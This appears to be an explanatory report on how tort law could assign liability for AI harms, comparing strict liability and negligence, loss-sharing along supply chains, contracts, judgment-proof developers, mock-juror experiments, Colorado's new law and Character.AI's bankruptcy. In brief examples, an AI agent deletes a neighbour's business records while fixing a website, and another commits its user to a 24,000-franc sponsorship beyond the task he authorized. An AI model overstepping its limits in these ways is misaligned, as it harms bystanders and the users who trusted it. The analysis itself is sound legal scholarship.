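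Some courts also use a consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary customer would expect. This test would suit the patient much better, because most people would expect a pharmacy's assistant not to recommend a dangerous combination of drugs, and she could prove that it did by producing the conversation. The test is harder to apply to an agent that carries out long tasks by itself, since ordinary people have few settled expectations about what it might do.

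In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This also helps claimants, because the company has the records. But a jury still has to weigh costs against benefits, and a developer that persuades it that the benefits are greater pays no damages.

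### Benefits that developers don't collect

The main dispute about strict liability for AI is whether tort law should be secondary to regulation or central to AI governance. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, gives tort a subsidiary role, filling gaps until the United States has proper AI regulation and supporting that regulation afterwards. If they had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the basic problem is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, and that liability corrects this directly. He also argues that regulators know less about frontier models than the companies that train them, and have to write their rules before anyone has seen how a system fails.

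Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could discourage useful innovation, because a developer would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model whose programming lessons also help a crypto thief. Suppose the lessons are worth $10 million a year to society, earn the developer $2 million, and help thieves do $3 million of harm. If the developer had to pay for the thefts, it would stop the lessons, and society would lose $7 million a year. Under negligence, it could keep offering them as long as it used reasonable safeguards. This is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence as the basis of AI tort law.

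Weil answers that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. That is false in the example, because the developer compares the harm with the $2 million it earns, not with the $10 million. His better reply is that governments should use grants, tax credits or prizes to reward developers for benefits they don't collect, instead of leaving victims uncompensated. Exemption from liability is a poorly targeted subsidy, since it helps a careful developer with a harmful feature as much as one with a useful feature.

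But the subsidy would also need to be well targeted. If the developer could collect a grant for research costs and still drop the feature, the grant would not persuade it to keep teaching programming. Weil's case is strongest where a cheap safeguard would prevent most of the harm and preserve the benefits, because strict liability would then mostly lead developers to adopt the safeguard. When people need the same lesson for both good and harmful uses, Ramakrishnan's case is at its strongest.

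Both sides qualify their positions. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that strict liability may be especially valuable where carelessness is hard to judge or prove, as it is for many harms with diffuse causes. Weil accepts that tort law can't deal with election interference, or with the pressure that one company's release puts on its rivals to hurry. He relies on punitive damages as well as strict liability for harms too large for any company to pay for.

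Weil would prefer a legislature to introduce strict liability, because courts may take too long. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, distrusts new laws aimed at a particular technology. He argues that legislators can't predict how it will develop, that large companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and that general tort law can already cope. But general tort law includes strict liability for dangerous activities, so a judge who extended that liability to hacking tests would arguably be doing what he recommends. His objection applies more strongly to a statute whose definition of "AI" may soon be out of date.

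### Criminals and free models

Strict liability would not automatically make a developer pay for every crime someone commits with its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts usually excuse a defendant from liability for misuse it could not foresee. AI developers will find it difficult to use that defence because they have publicly warned about many kinds of misuse. Judges can still reject such claims on policy grounds, and states have differed widely on whether gun manufacturers should pay for mass shootings.

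A developer controls a model's malfunctions much better than it controls criminals, so one possible compromise is to apply strict liability when a model malfunctions and negligence when a criminal misuses it. Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction would bring negligence somewhat closer to strict liability in malfunction cases, though the developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

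For misuse, Gans's model gives some support for requiring guardrails directly instead of relying on liability. If a guardrail stops attackers without hindering productive users, and the law requires all developers to use it, liability adds nothing. Without that requirement, strong competition gives each developer a reason to remove its guardrail unless liability is high enough. These results come from a mathematical model and depend on the guardrail working. In practice, many guardrails also block legitimate users, as the pharmacy's filter did.

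The difficulty is greater for open models. Their developers publish the numerical weights that make a model work, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it without paying. The developers can't recall the copies or monitor their use, and they have no customers who could absorb the cost of strict liability through higher prices. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that the rule could curtail open-source AI.

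Some legal scholars think this is no reason for an exemption. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi compares such an exemption to the discredited doctrine that charities should be immune from lawsuits, and argues that giving something away does not entitle the giver to cause harm. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) would hold open and proprietary models to the same standards, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research.

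A stolen password harms the victim just as much when the thief used a free model, but strict liability would affect companies that publish their model's weights very differently from those that sell access. A company that sells access could add a safeguard or raise its price after release, while one that has published the weights could do neither. It would have to decide before release whether to accept liability for the expected harm, and because it earns little from each user, it would often decide not to release the model. That may be the right result for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it probably isn't for a small model that mostly helps students.

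Kahn also warns that strict liability might push AI companies to enter their customers' lines of business. A developer that had to pay for the pharmacy's mistakes might prefer to run the assistant itself and keep the medical filter on. One firm would then make all the decisions that led to the patient's injury, which might make her safer, but pharmacies would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

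### Could contracts do the job?

Ball would rather let the parties divide the risk themselves. He proposes that AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent, with terms that depend on how dangerous the use is. A developer might promise to cover most of a florist's losses but much less of a hospital's. Legislators could set minimum terms, and participating developers would receive protection from tort claims. He does not think this would be enough for catastrophic risks.

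Shavell's analysis supports part of the idea. When customers know the risks perfectly, the choice of liability rule doesn't matter, because they will pay more for a safer product. The pharmacy might come fairly close to this, since it could test the developer's model, compare it with others and demand compensation for bad medical answers.

Even if the patient knew how often chat assistants in general gave dangerous advice, she couldn't tell whether this one was safer than average. Shavell shows that sellers then have no reason to be safer than average, since customers won't pay more for a difference they can't see. He concludes that courts should not let such sellers argue that their customers accepted the risk.

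The problem is bigger for people who have no contract with the developer. A reader of Ball's newsletter objected that the central question in AI liability is what happens when such a person is injured. Ball's proposal allows for terms that compensate third parties, but the parties writing the contract would have little reason to be generous to strangers. Hugging Face, for example, had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. If it had been able to negotiate, the terms it accepted would also have depended on what it could claim in tort without a contract. Ball's system therefore still needs a background liability rule, at least for bystanders.

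### What companies would hide

Written evidence that staff knew about a danger matters less under strict liability, which is partly why van der Merwe and colleagues suggest using strict liability instead of negligence for some risks. But the developer would still benefit if nobody could show that its product had caused the harm.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example pays for only 30% of the harm, because most victims never connect their injury with the product. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $6 million if it did nothing, $7.6 million if it ran the tests and $8.8 million if it also slowed down, so it would do nothing. With these figures, strict liability would not lead the developer to take either precaution once it pays for less than half of the harm.

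Strict liability does not always lead to more safety, and negligence might do better here. If a court makes a developer that skipped the tests pay for all the harm victims can trace to it, skipping them costs $6 million and running them costs $4 million, so the developer runs them. This advantage disappears if the court awards damages only for the harm that the tests would have prevented, because skipping them then costs $2.4 million. It may also disappear because claimants in negligence have more to prove, so fewer of them will sue.

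Under strict liability, a developer could even make harm harder to trace on purpose. Suppose victims could trace all the harm, but the developer could spend $1 million to delete the conversation records and reduce the traceable share to 30%. Deleting the records and taking no precautions would cost it an expected $7 million, compared with $13 million for keeping the records and taking both precautions. Expected harm would rise from $6 million to $20 million. Under negligence, a developer that had run the tests would owe nothing, so it would have little reason to delete the records. It would be more tempted to avoid finding out whether its tests were good enough.

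Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of tort liability in general will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and that only regulation can fix this. He wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to check that developers are looking for dangers properly. An article in Lawfare favors negligence because it directs attention to the people who build and manage AI systems. A negligence trial could make public the decision to cut medical testing to four days, and other developers might learn from it. Under strict liability, the developer might pay damages without that decision becoming public.

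A legal duty to keep conversation records would remove much of the gain from deleting them, and it would make strict liability work better in the pharmacy case. It would also put customers' privacy at risk, because the records would contain whatever customers had told the pharmacy about their health.

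## How should liability be divided along the AI supply chain?

A strictly liable company has a reason to take even the precautions that no court can see, because it pays for the whole loss that results if it skips them. But in the pharmacy case, two companies could have prevented the injury. If a court divides the loss between them, each pays only part of it and has less reason to take care.

Many supply chains are longer than this one. For example, one company might sell training data, another train the model, a third fine-tune it for health questions, and a fourth put it on a website. A user then decides what to type and whether to believe the answer. Any of them could make an injury less likely, but each can also argue, often with some justification, that the next one should have caught the problem.

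### Half the loss, too little care

Suppose the developer could restore the missing drug tables, and the pharmacy could repair its medical filter to stop blocking harmless questions. With neither precaution, the expected harm to patients is $12 million. Each precaution costs $3 million and reduces that harm by $5 million, whatever the other company does. Both are worth taking because together they prevent $10 million of expected harm for $6 million.

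If each company has to pay half of the harm, spending $3 million on the tables would save the developer only $2.5 million, so it leaves them out. The pharmacy leaves the filter off for the same reason. Each then expects to pay $6 million, rather than the $4 million it would expect to pay if both took care.

Dividing the loss unequally between two companies doesn't give both a financial reason to take precautions, because each would need to bear at least 60% of the loss for its precaution to pay for itself. If five companies shared the loss equally, each would take only precautions that prevent at least $5 of harm for every dollar spent.

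This weakens the case for strict liability over negligence. The slower release schedule in the earlier example cost $3 million and prevented $6 million of harm. A developer that paid for only 40% of the harm would save just $2.4 million in damages by slowing down, so it would keep the faster schedule even under strict liability.

### Holmström's theorem

The economist Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no other way of sharing solves the problem. His proof concerns partners who divide the proceeds of their joint work when nobody can observe how hard each of them tried, but the same argument applies to companies dividing a loss.

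Let company *i* spend *x*ᵢ on care and pay a share *s*ᵢ of the expected harm *H*. It stops spending when one more dollar saves it only a dollar:

−*s*ᵢ · ∂*H*/∂*x*ᵢ = 1

Society would want it to continue until −∂*H*/∂*x*ᵢ = 1. The two conditions match only if *s*ᵢ is 1, so every company's share would have to be 100%, but the companies' shares of one loss add up to 100%. Formulas in which the shares vary with the size of the loss also fail if the companies together pay exactly the loss and nothing else affects what each one owes.

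Two options remain. A court can make payment depend on what each company did, as a fault rule does, or the companies can together pay more than the loss. The table shows the developer's total expected cost in millions of dollars, including the $3 million if the developer spends it. The pharmacy's costs are the same with the roles reversed.

| Rule | Pharmacy takes care: developer does / doesn't | Pharmacy doesn't: developer does / doesn't | Who takes care |
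|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays half the harm, regardless of fault | 4 / 3.5 | 6.5 / 6 | Neither |
| Only careless companies pay, and share the harm if both were careless | 3 / 7 | 3 / 6 | Both |
| Each pays for all the harm, regardless of fault | 5 / 7 | 10 / 12 | Both |

Under the fault rule, a developer that skips its precaution while the pharmacy takes care pays for all the harm. This gives the developer a strong incentive to take precautions, but only those that a court can check. Patients also bear the remaining $2 million of harm.

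Making each company pay for all the harm works even for hidden precautions. The patient would receive her damages once, and the second payment would go to the state. But the two careful companies would expect to pay $10 million in all, although their precautions and the remaining harm cost society only $8 million. If the assistant were worth $9 million to them, they would withdraw it. The state could return the extra $2 million in fixed payments, but only if it knew how much risk remained. Companies would also have a reason to settle quietly with injured patients before the state learned of the injuries. American courts do not normally double damages in this way, though punitive damages sometimes have a similar effect.

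### When one company can't pay

Under joint and several liability, an injured patient can collect her whole loss from any liable company. Under proportionate liability, each company pays only its own share. Courts have chosen between these rules mainly to decide who bears the loss when a defendant can't pay.

A victim can recover far more under joint and several liability than under proportionate liability. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a victim who is 1% at fault for her own $100,000 injury. With joint and several liability, she can collect the other $99,000 from a defendant who was also 1% at fault. If only that defendant could pay, she would receive $1,000 under proportionate liability.

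Many American states compromise. Some apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with more than half of the fault. California applies it to economic losses such as hospital bills, but generally makes negligent defendants pay only their own share of damages for pain and suffering. Other states divide an insolvent defendant's share among everyone else in proportion to fault. A California appeals court did this in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), where two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault had to pay 20% and 80% of the damages.

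Where a defendant's share of fault must reach a threshold before it is liable for the whole loss, the result can depend on whether the court adds up the faults of people in one organization. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. Neither share reached the state's 60% threshold alone, but the appeals court added them together, so the employer was liable for the whole loss. A claimant whose injury had many small causes inside one developer would benefit from the same approach, though she could not use it to combine the developer's share with the pharmacy's.

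If every company can pay, joint and several liability does little to improve safety, because the companies can divide the damages among themselves afterwards. The developer still bears part of the loss, as it would under proportionate liability. The rule has more effect when one company can't pay its share. A pharmacy that may have to cover a bankrupt developer's share has a reason to buy from a developer with assets or insurance.

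### When nobody knows whose product it was

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman with tumours sued makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that had together sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would owe a share of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

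Lior thinks market-share liability could suit AI because a few companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some harms may appear only years later. She adds that it would give companies a reason to keep better records of which products they released. But she acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use the doctrine beyond DES cases, partly because it requires practically identical products.

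That requirement has a good economic reason. Every company's DES was equally dangerous, so over many cases what a company paid roughly matched the harm its pills had done. AI models can differ greatly in safety. If liability were divided by market share, a developer with a fifth of the market that spent $3 million to prevent $5 million of harm would save only $1 million in liability, and its rivals would save the other $4 million.

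| | Joint and several | Proportionate | Market-share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the claimant must prove** | That each company she sues is liable for the same injury | The same; the court must also set percentages | That this kind of product injured her, and that the companies she sues sold a substantial share of it |
| **What she recovers** | The whole loss, if any liable company can pay | Nothing for companies that can't pay or that she can't reach | Only the market shares of the companies she sues |
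| **Effect on safety** | Companies choose and watch their partners more carefully | Each company bears only its own share | A safer company pays as much as a careless rival of the same size |

The pharmacy patient does not need market-share liability, because she knows whose assistant she used. The doctrine would be more useful to someone whose bank login was stolen by a thief who used an unknown model. Even then, a court would struggle to measure the market share of a model that people download for free.

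### Contribution and indemnity

A defendant that has paid more than its share can usually bring a contribution claim against the others. Suppose the patient loses $100,000 and sues only the pharmacy. If a court would assign 30% of the fault to the developer, the pharmacy can pay her the full amount and then claim $30,000 from the developer.

This helps with the many-hands problem because it moves part of the work of proof to someone better able to do it. The patient only has to prove that the pharmacy is liable. The pharmacy has more money for experts and knows which model it bought, and it may have a contractual right to see the developer's test results. But it can claim contribution only if the developer was also liable to the patient. If a court held that the developer of a general-purpose model owed her no duty, the pharmacy would bear the whole loss.

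Companies can also agree on the division before anyone is hurt, through an indemnity clause in which one company promises to cover what the other has to pay. The clause doesn't normally stop the patient from suing either company, but it determines which one ultimately bears the loss.

Moving the whole loss to one company can be better than splitting it. If the pharmacy fully indemnified the developer in the earlier example, the pharmacy would repair its filter, because spending $3 million would now save it $5 million. It would also gain by paying the developer up to $5 million to restore the drug tables, as long as it could check that the developer had done so. If it couldn't check, the developer would have no reason to restore them, but repairing the filter alone would still be better than taking no precautions.

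In practice, a liability clause may favour whoever has more bargaining power. A small pharmacy that signs a large developer's standard terms may accept liability for faults in a model it cannot inspect. Contracts can even reduce what people outside them can claim. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a case about software meant to help prevent heart disease. The court held that the developer owed no duty of care in reading scans and making diagnoses because the software licence left final responsibility for those tasks to the clinic.

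### If the developer raises its price

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the economics of such bargains. In its setup, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot lowers the agencies' running costs but sometimes gives harmful advice. More safety training makes accidents rarer, though each extra batch of data helps less than the last. The provider's training benefits every agency, while an agency's own training benefits only that agency.

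The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. It then bargains with each agency over the access fee. Finally, the agencies choose how much to spend on safety themselves and how much to sell. The model covers ordinary errors but not catastrophes. It also assumes that the agencies are alike and that AI doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business.

In the basic version, only the agencies pay for accidents. The provider still spends something on safety because agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it spends this money before the bargaining starts, so it can't get the full value. If it charges a subscription fee and has half of the bargaining power, it collects half of what its training is worth to the agencies. Tsoy finds that the provider may therefore spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole, while competition generally pushes the agencies to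 spend more than that.

In an appendix, the provider is liable too. If the law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, safety spending and profits don't change. Suppose accidents cost an agency an average of 10 cents per query, and a new law makes the provider pay 4 cents of that. The provider raises its fee by 4 cents, which cancels out the agency's savings.

This is consistent with Holmström, whose problem arises when companies can't bargain over precautions. In the appendix, the provider and each agency bargain over the agency's safety spending as well as the fee, so each side can insist on precautions that benefit them both. A large developer might negotiate safety terms with a national pharmacy chain and inspect its filter, but it is unlikely to do so with thousands of small customers who click "accept". For those customers, the legal split probably matters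 more than the model suggests.

Liability that adds to what the industry already pays can raise or lower safety spending. In the model, the amount of safety training rises and falls with the product of two quantities:

(highest price any customer would pay − unavoidable costs) × (accident costs that training can reduce)

If the first is $50 per sale and the second is $2, their product is 100. Suppose a new liability adds $5 of accident costs that no training could prevent and $1 of costs that training could prevent. The first falls to $45 and the second rises to $3, so the product rises to 135 and the companies train more. If the liability adds the same $5 but only 10 cents of preventable costs, the product falls to 45 × 2.1 = 94.5 and they train less. The unavoidable costs reduce sales, so there are fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. But fewer sales also mean fewer accidents,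 so less safety spending does not necessarily mean more harm.

The effect of liability depends on which harms a developer has to pay for. A developer that is liable for wrong answers about warfarin should test more, because testing can prevent many of them. But making it pay for every crime that someone commits with the help of a programming lesson may mostly shrink its business.

### What jurors do with the AI's share of the blame

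Both proportionate liability and contribution claims depend on someone turning a messy story into percentages. In American trials that is often a jury. In November 2026 Nguyen, Xu and colleagues reported an experiment with 199 American adults, recruited online, who acted as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories in which someone lost $100,000:

- A fan uses AI and other software to make fake recordings of an influencer being kidnapped. A scammer finds them online and tricks her husband into paying a ransom.
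- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan that a friend passed on, along with the friend's own advice to fast. He ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later repeats long passages to strangers. The author loses his book deal.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix his slow website. It deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share.

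The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI system itself. About 36% of them gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the other three.

In 71 of the 97 cases where a juror had blamed the AI, removing the AI shifted at least part of its share to the victim or the user rather than to the company responsible for the system. One juror in the novel case had put 10% on the author, 40% on the company, 35% on the editor and 15% on the AI. With the AI removed, the juror cut the company's share to 30% and raised the author's to 25% and the editor's to 45%.

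Some of this is arithmetic, because everyone else's percentage rises when a juror removes the AI and scales up the other shares in proportion. Even allowing for that, the victim or the user gained extra blame in 26 of 95 cases. A juror who moved blame away from the company in the kidnapping or diet story was arguably correcting herself, because the researchers wrote those stories so that the company had not contributed to the harm. But most of the jurors who blamed the AI did so in the other two stories, where the company had contributed.

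In the last stage, the researchers told jurors how their percentages would turn into money. Some learned about a rule with a sharp threshold, such as joint and several liability for any company with at least 51% of the fault. An on-screen calculator showed who would owe what. This information changed very little, with only 10 of 258 answers crossing the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned only about gradual rules. Across all the rules, knowing the consequences made an outcome on the victim's side of the threshold an estimated 4 percentage points more likely, with a margin of error from almost zero to nearly 8.

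The few jurors who did cross the threshold seldom admitted to thinking about money. One raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, and explained the change by supposing that the company had led the editor to think the manuscript would be safe, a detail that was not in the story.

The researchers conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would find fault where there was none to make a rich defendant pay. The experiment partly supports this, but real jurors deliberate together and hear lawyers argue, and the participants all had university degrees. Joint liability also wouldn't help a victim if jurors shifted the AI's blame onto her, because her share of the fault would still reduce her damages. In a state that bars claims by anyone even slightly at fault, she might get nothing. And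 because a single company both developed and deployed the AI in every story, the results don't show how jurors would divide blame between a developer and a deployer such as a pharmacy.

### Could a log settle it?

Better evidence might make the percentages less arbitrary. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts use an AI agent's logs to find where it went beyond the task its user had authorized. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorized it to contact people, and a log could show whether it had asked him about the money.

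Yao would treat such cases differently depending on who controlled what. If a user directs every step, the AI is a tool, and the developer is liable for defects and missing warnings. If a person relies on the AI's expertise, the closest comparison is professional advice. If an agent changes its own goals without checking with anyone, Yao compares it to an employee who leaves his work to pursue his own business, but also considers strict product liability.

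This would work best for disputes between a user and a developer. The pharmacy patient's conversation log would show that she mentioned warfarin and got a bad answer, which is enough to clear her of most blame. It wouldn't show that an engineer had thrown out the drug tables or that a manager had cut the testing.

Companies also design the logs. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Alex Chan warns of "algorithmic defensive design", in which developers shape both a medical AI's recommendations and the record that courts will later use to judge them. For example, an assistant that ends every answer with "ask your pharmacist" may produce a record that looks good in court without making anyone safer. Chan also argues that when several parties jointly cause an injury, the court should score each one's marginal responsibility instead of naming one as the cause. This fits the economics of prevention,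 which depends on how much each party's extra care would have reduced the risk, but a court would need to estimate this reduction for every company in the chain.

### Colorado's relative-fault rule

Under a Colorado law enacted in May 2026 and effective in January 2027, courts will divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer of an automated system according to their relative fault. The rule applies when the system materially influences an important decision about a person, such as one on hiring, lending, housing or health care, and that decision violates the state's existing anti-discrimination laws. The law firm Lathrop GPM explains in *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* that the rule creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows.

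The developer isn't liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer did not intend, document, market, advertise, configure or contract for. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* advises developers to spell out the intended uses. That could make customers more careful, but it could also lead a developer to describe its product so narrowly that most real uses fall outside the description.

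The law also bars contracts from indemnifying a company for its own discriminatory acts, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A developer can still charge a higher access fee to cover the expected cost of claims, as in Tsoy's model. Unlike a full indemnity, a fixed fee agreed in advance leaves the developer with a reason to fix its system, because each further claim still costs it money.

A rejected job applicant would therefore have to deal with each company's share of the liability, and might lose part of her damages if one of them couldn't pay. The rule would not apply to the pharmacy patient, because nobody discriminated against her.

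### Treating the chain as one enterprise

Benny Chan proposed the opposite approach for medicine in *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022). He would treat the physician, the hospital and the manufacturer of a clinical AI system as a single enterprise and hold them strictly liable together. An injured patient would not need to work out which of them had failed.

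The idea comes from American consumer protection cases. In *Delaware Watch Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1964), a federal appeals court disregarded the formal separation between companies because the people behind them were running one business through a "maze of interrelated companies". The law professor David Vladeck suggested in 2014 that courts could extend this approach to the many firms that make parts for a driverless car, and Chan adapts his suggestion to hospitals.

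The analogy is imperfect because a hospital and the developer that sells it software are usually independent businesses with opposing interests. In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie objects that proposals for strict enterprise liability in medicine stretch tort principles too far.

Chan's approach would clearly make it easier for patients to recover damages. He also expects it to give everyone involved a strong incentive to take care, but that is less certain because the members of the enterprise still have to divide the damages among themselves. If they do so by fixed shares, each bears only part of the loss and so has too little incentive to take care, which is the problem Holmström identified. To avoid this, they would need contracts that reward each member's precautions, or one member with the power to check on the others. A physician who uses the software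 for ten minutes a day has little power to check on its manufacturer.

Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, would hold one party, the hospital, liable for negligent injuries anywhere within its system, partly because a medical AI system can work well in one place and badly in another, and a hospital is well placed to notice. They add the condition that the hospital must have access to the information it needs. A pharmacy that had to answer for the whole chain would need the same access, and one line about drug interactions in a long document would hardly provide it.

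## What if the harm is larger than the company can pay?

Holding one company liable for a whole supply chain helps only if that company can pay. A national pharmacy chain can afford one patient's hospital bill, but it might not be able to pay if a faulty update to its AI assistant injured fifty thousand customers in a week. Many AI developers couldn't either. A company with too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause is called judgment-proof.

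### Nothing more to lose

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a company treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm, and the developer that might cause it has $100 million. A $5 million precaution would lower the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%, preventing $10 million of harm on average, so society should want it. But the developer can't lose more than $100 million, so the precaution lowers its expected loss by only $1 million, and it doesn't spend the $5 million.

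An employee with few savings may also be unable to pay for the harm she causes, but her employer can pay in her place. If the company cannot pay, there may be nobody else to do so.

A strictly liable company takes less care the fewer assets it has, and none if it has very few. Shavell found that this problem is smaller under negligence. Under strict liability, the precaution only reduces the chance that the developer will have to pay. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, so the precaution removes the entire 2% risk of losing its assets. The table shows the result for developers of three sizes, in millions of dollars.

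| Developer's assets | What the precaution saves it under strict liability | What the precaution saves it under negligence | Does it spend $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | Under neither rule |
| 300 | 3 | 6 | Only under negligence |
| 600 | 6 | 12 | Under both |

MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, agrees that strict liability and negligence give different incentives once a company can't pay in full. This is a point in favour of negligence for mid-sized companies, but only for precautions that a court can check. A developer that slows its release schedule doesn't reduce its liability under negligence if no court would notice the change.

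Neither rule has much effect on the decision to launch. In the example, the expected cost of an accident without the precaution is $20 million to society but $2 million to the developer. If launching earns the developer $3 million, it will launch.

Limited assets also distort the choice between kinds of risk. Suppose the same developer can choose between two designs. One has a 10% chance of doing $50 million of harm, which the developer would pay in full, so its expected payment is $5 million. The other has a 0.1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm. That design does twice as much harm on average, but the developer expects to pay only $100,000, because it would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone. A company that considers only what it expects to pay will therefore work hard to prevent frequent small accidents and do little about rare enormous ones.

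The largest AI developers are much less exposed to this problem than the one in the example. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for almost any accident that has happened so far, and its owners have a lot to lose. But some of the harms that worry safety researchers, such as an engineered pandemic, would exceed the value of any company. Many smaller firms also build on the largest developers' models, and some have almost no assets. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo, an AI voice generator that a group of voice actors had sued, estimated its assets at $245,224 when it filed for bankruptcy in May 2026, and that the judge paused the actors' case.

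### Do companies really behave this way?

Economists have tested the theory mostly on pollution and other industrial hazards. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) studied whether American companies moved hazardous work into small firms that victims would gain little by suing. They compared more and less hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980, when workers were increasingly suing over diseases that take decades to appear, such as those caused by asbestos. The number of small firms grew faster in the more hazardous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability raised the number of small corporations across the American economy by about 20%.

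That is a very large effect, and the study's design can't fully support it. Small firms could have grown in hazardous industries for other reasons, such as a general move towards contracting out work. The study also counted firms rather than injuries, so it doesn't show that the work became more dangerous.

Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) had a better comparison. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent company does not have to pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution merely because it controls the subsidiary. Some regional appeals courts had already been protecting parents, so the ruling changed the law only in regions where courts had made parents pay more readily. Akey and Appel compared the toxic emissions of subsidiaries' plants in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling. Where parents gained protection, emissions rose by 5% to 9%. Production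 did not seem to explain the rise, but the plants had apparently invested less in equipment that reduces pollution.

This is good evidence that a parent's liability affects what its subsidiary spends on safety. The effect is modest, though, perhaps because other environmental laws still applied to every plant. Plants also report their own emissions, and liability may affect routine pollution differently from rare disasters.

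Judson Boomhower (2019) studied a remedy that Texas applied to oil producers. Producers are supposed to plug wells that run dry, but a bankrupt producer leaves the job to the state. From 2001, Texas required every producer to post a bond or similar guarantee, from which the state could recover some of its costs. The rule took effect for each producer when its annual registration came up for renewal, so some had to comply months before others for reasons unrelated to how they operated. Boomhower could therefore compare producers that already needed a bond with those that didn't yet.

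About one producer in twenty left the industry almost immediately, mostly small firms that tended to have worse environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil output by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% kept theirs the same. Pollution and abandoned wells also declined sharply. The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on who left, because it relies more on comparing the years before and after the rule. Even so, Boomhower's study is the most encouraging of the three for lawmakers, because a fairly small guarantee seems to have removed many of the producers most likely to leave environmental damage behind.

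None of these studies covers software. An AI developer could copy the companies in Ringleb and Wiggins's study by running its most dangerous tests in a subsidiary with few assets, but nobody has measured whether any developer does.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI's app lets people chat with bots, often modelled on celebrities or fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and other families later sued too. The company then added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its bots. In early 2026 it agreed to settle five of the cases, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). On October 12, 2026, it filed for Chapter 11, a form of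 bankruptcy that lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or looks for a buyer.

In its court filing, the company attributed its failure only partly to lawsuits, although the timing might suggest that they caused it. It cited the high cost of the business, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

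Character.AI's computing costs alone look large enough to have bankrupted it. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, and another $2.5 million a month on staff. Its revenue from all sources had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, which would not have covered its 2026 computing costs, even before staff and legal costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems.

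Liability may still have hastened the end. The lawsuits probably made investors less willing to cover further losses, and the restrictions on teenagers may have driven users away. Separating these effects from that of the computing bill would require comparing Character.AI with a similar company that had the same costs but no lawsuits. The safety changes are slightly better evidence that liability affected the company's behaviour, since they came after families sued, but senators and state regulators were also pressing the company at the time.

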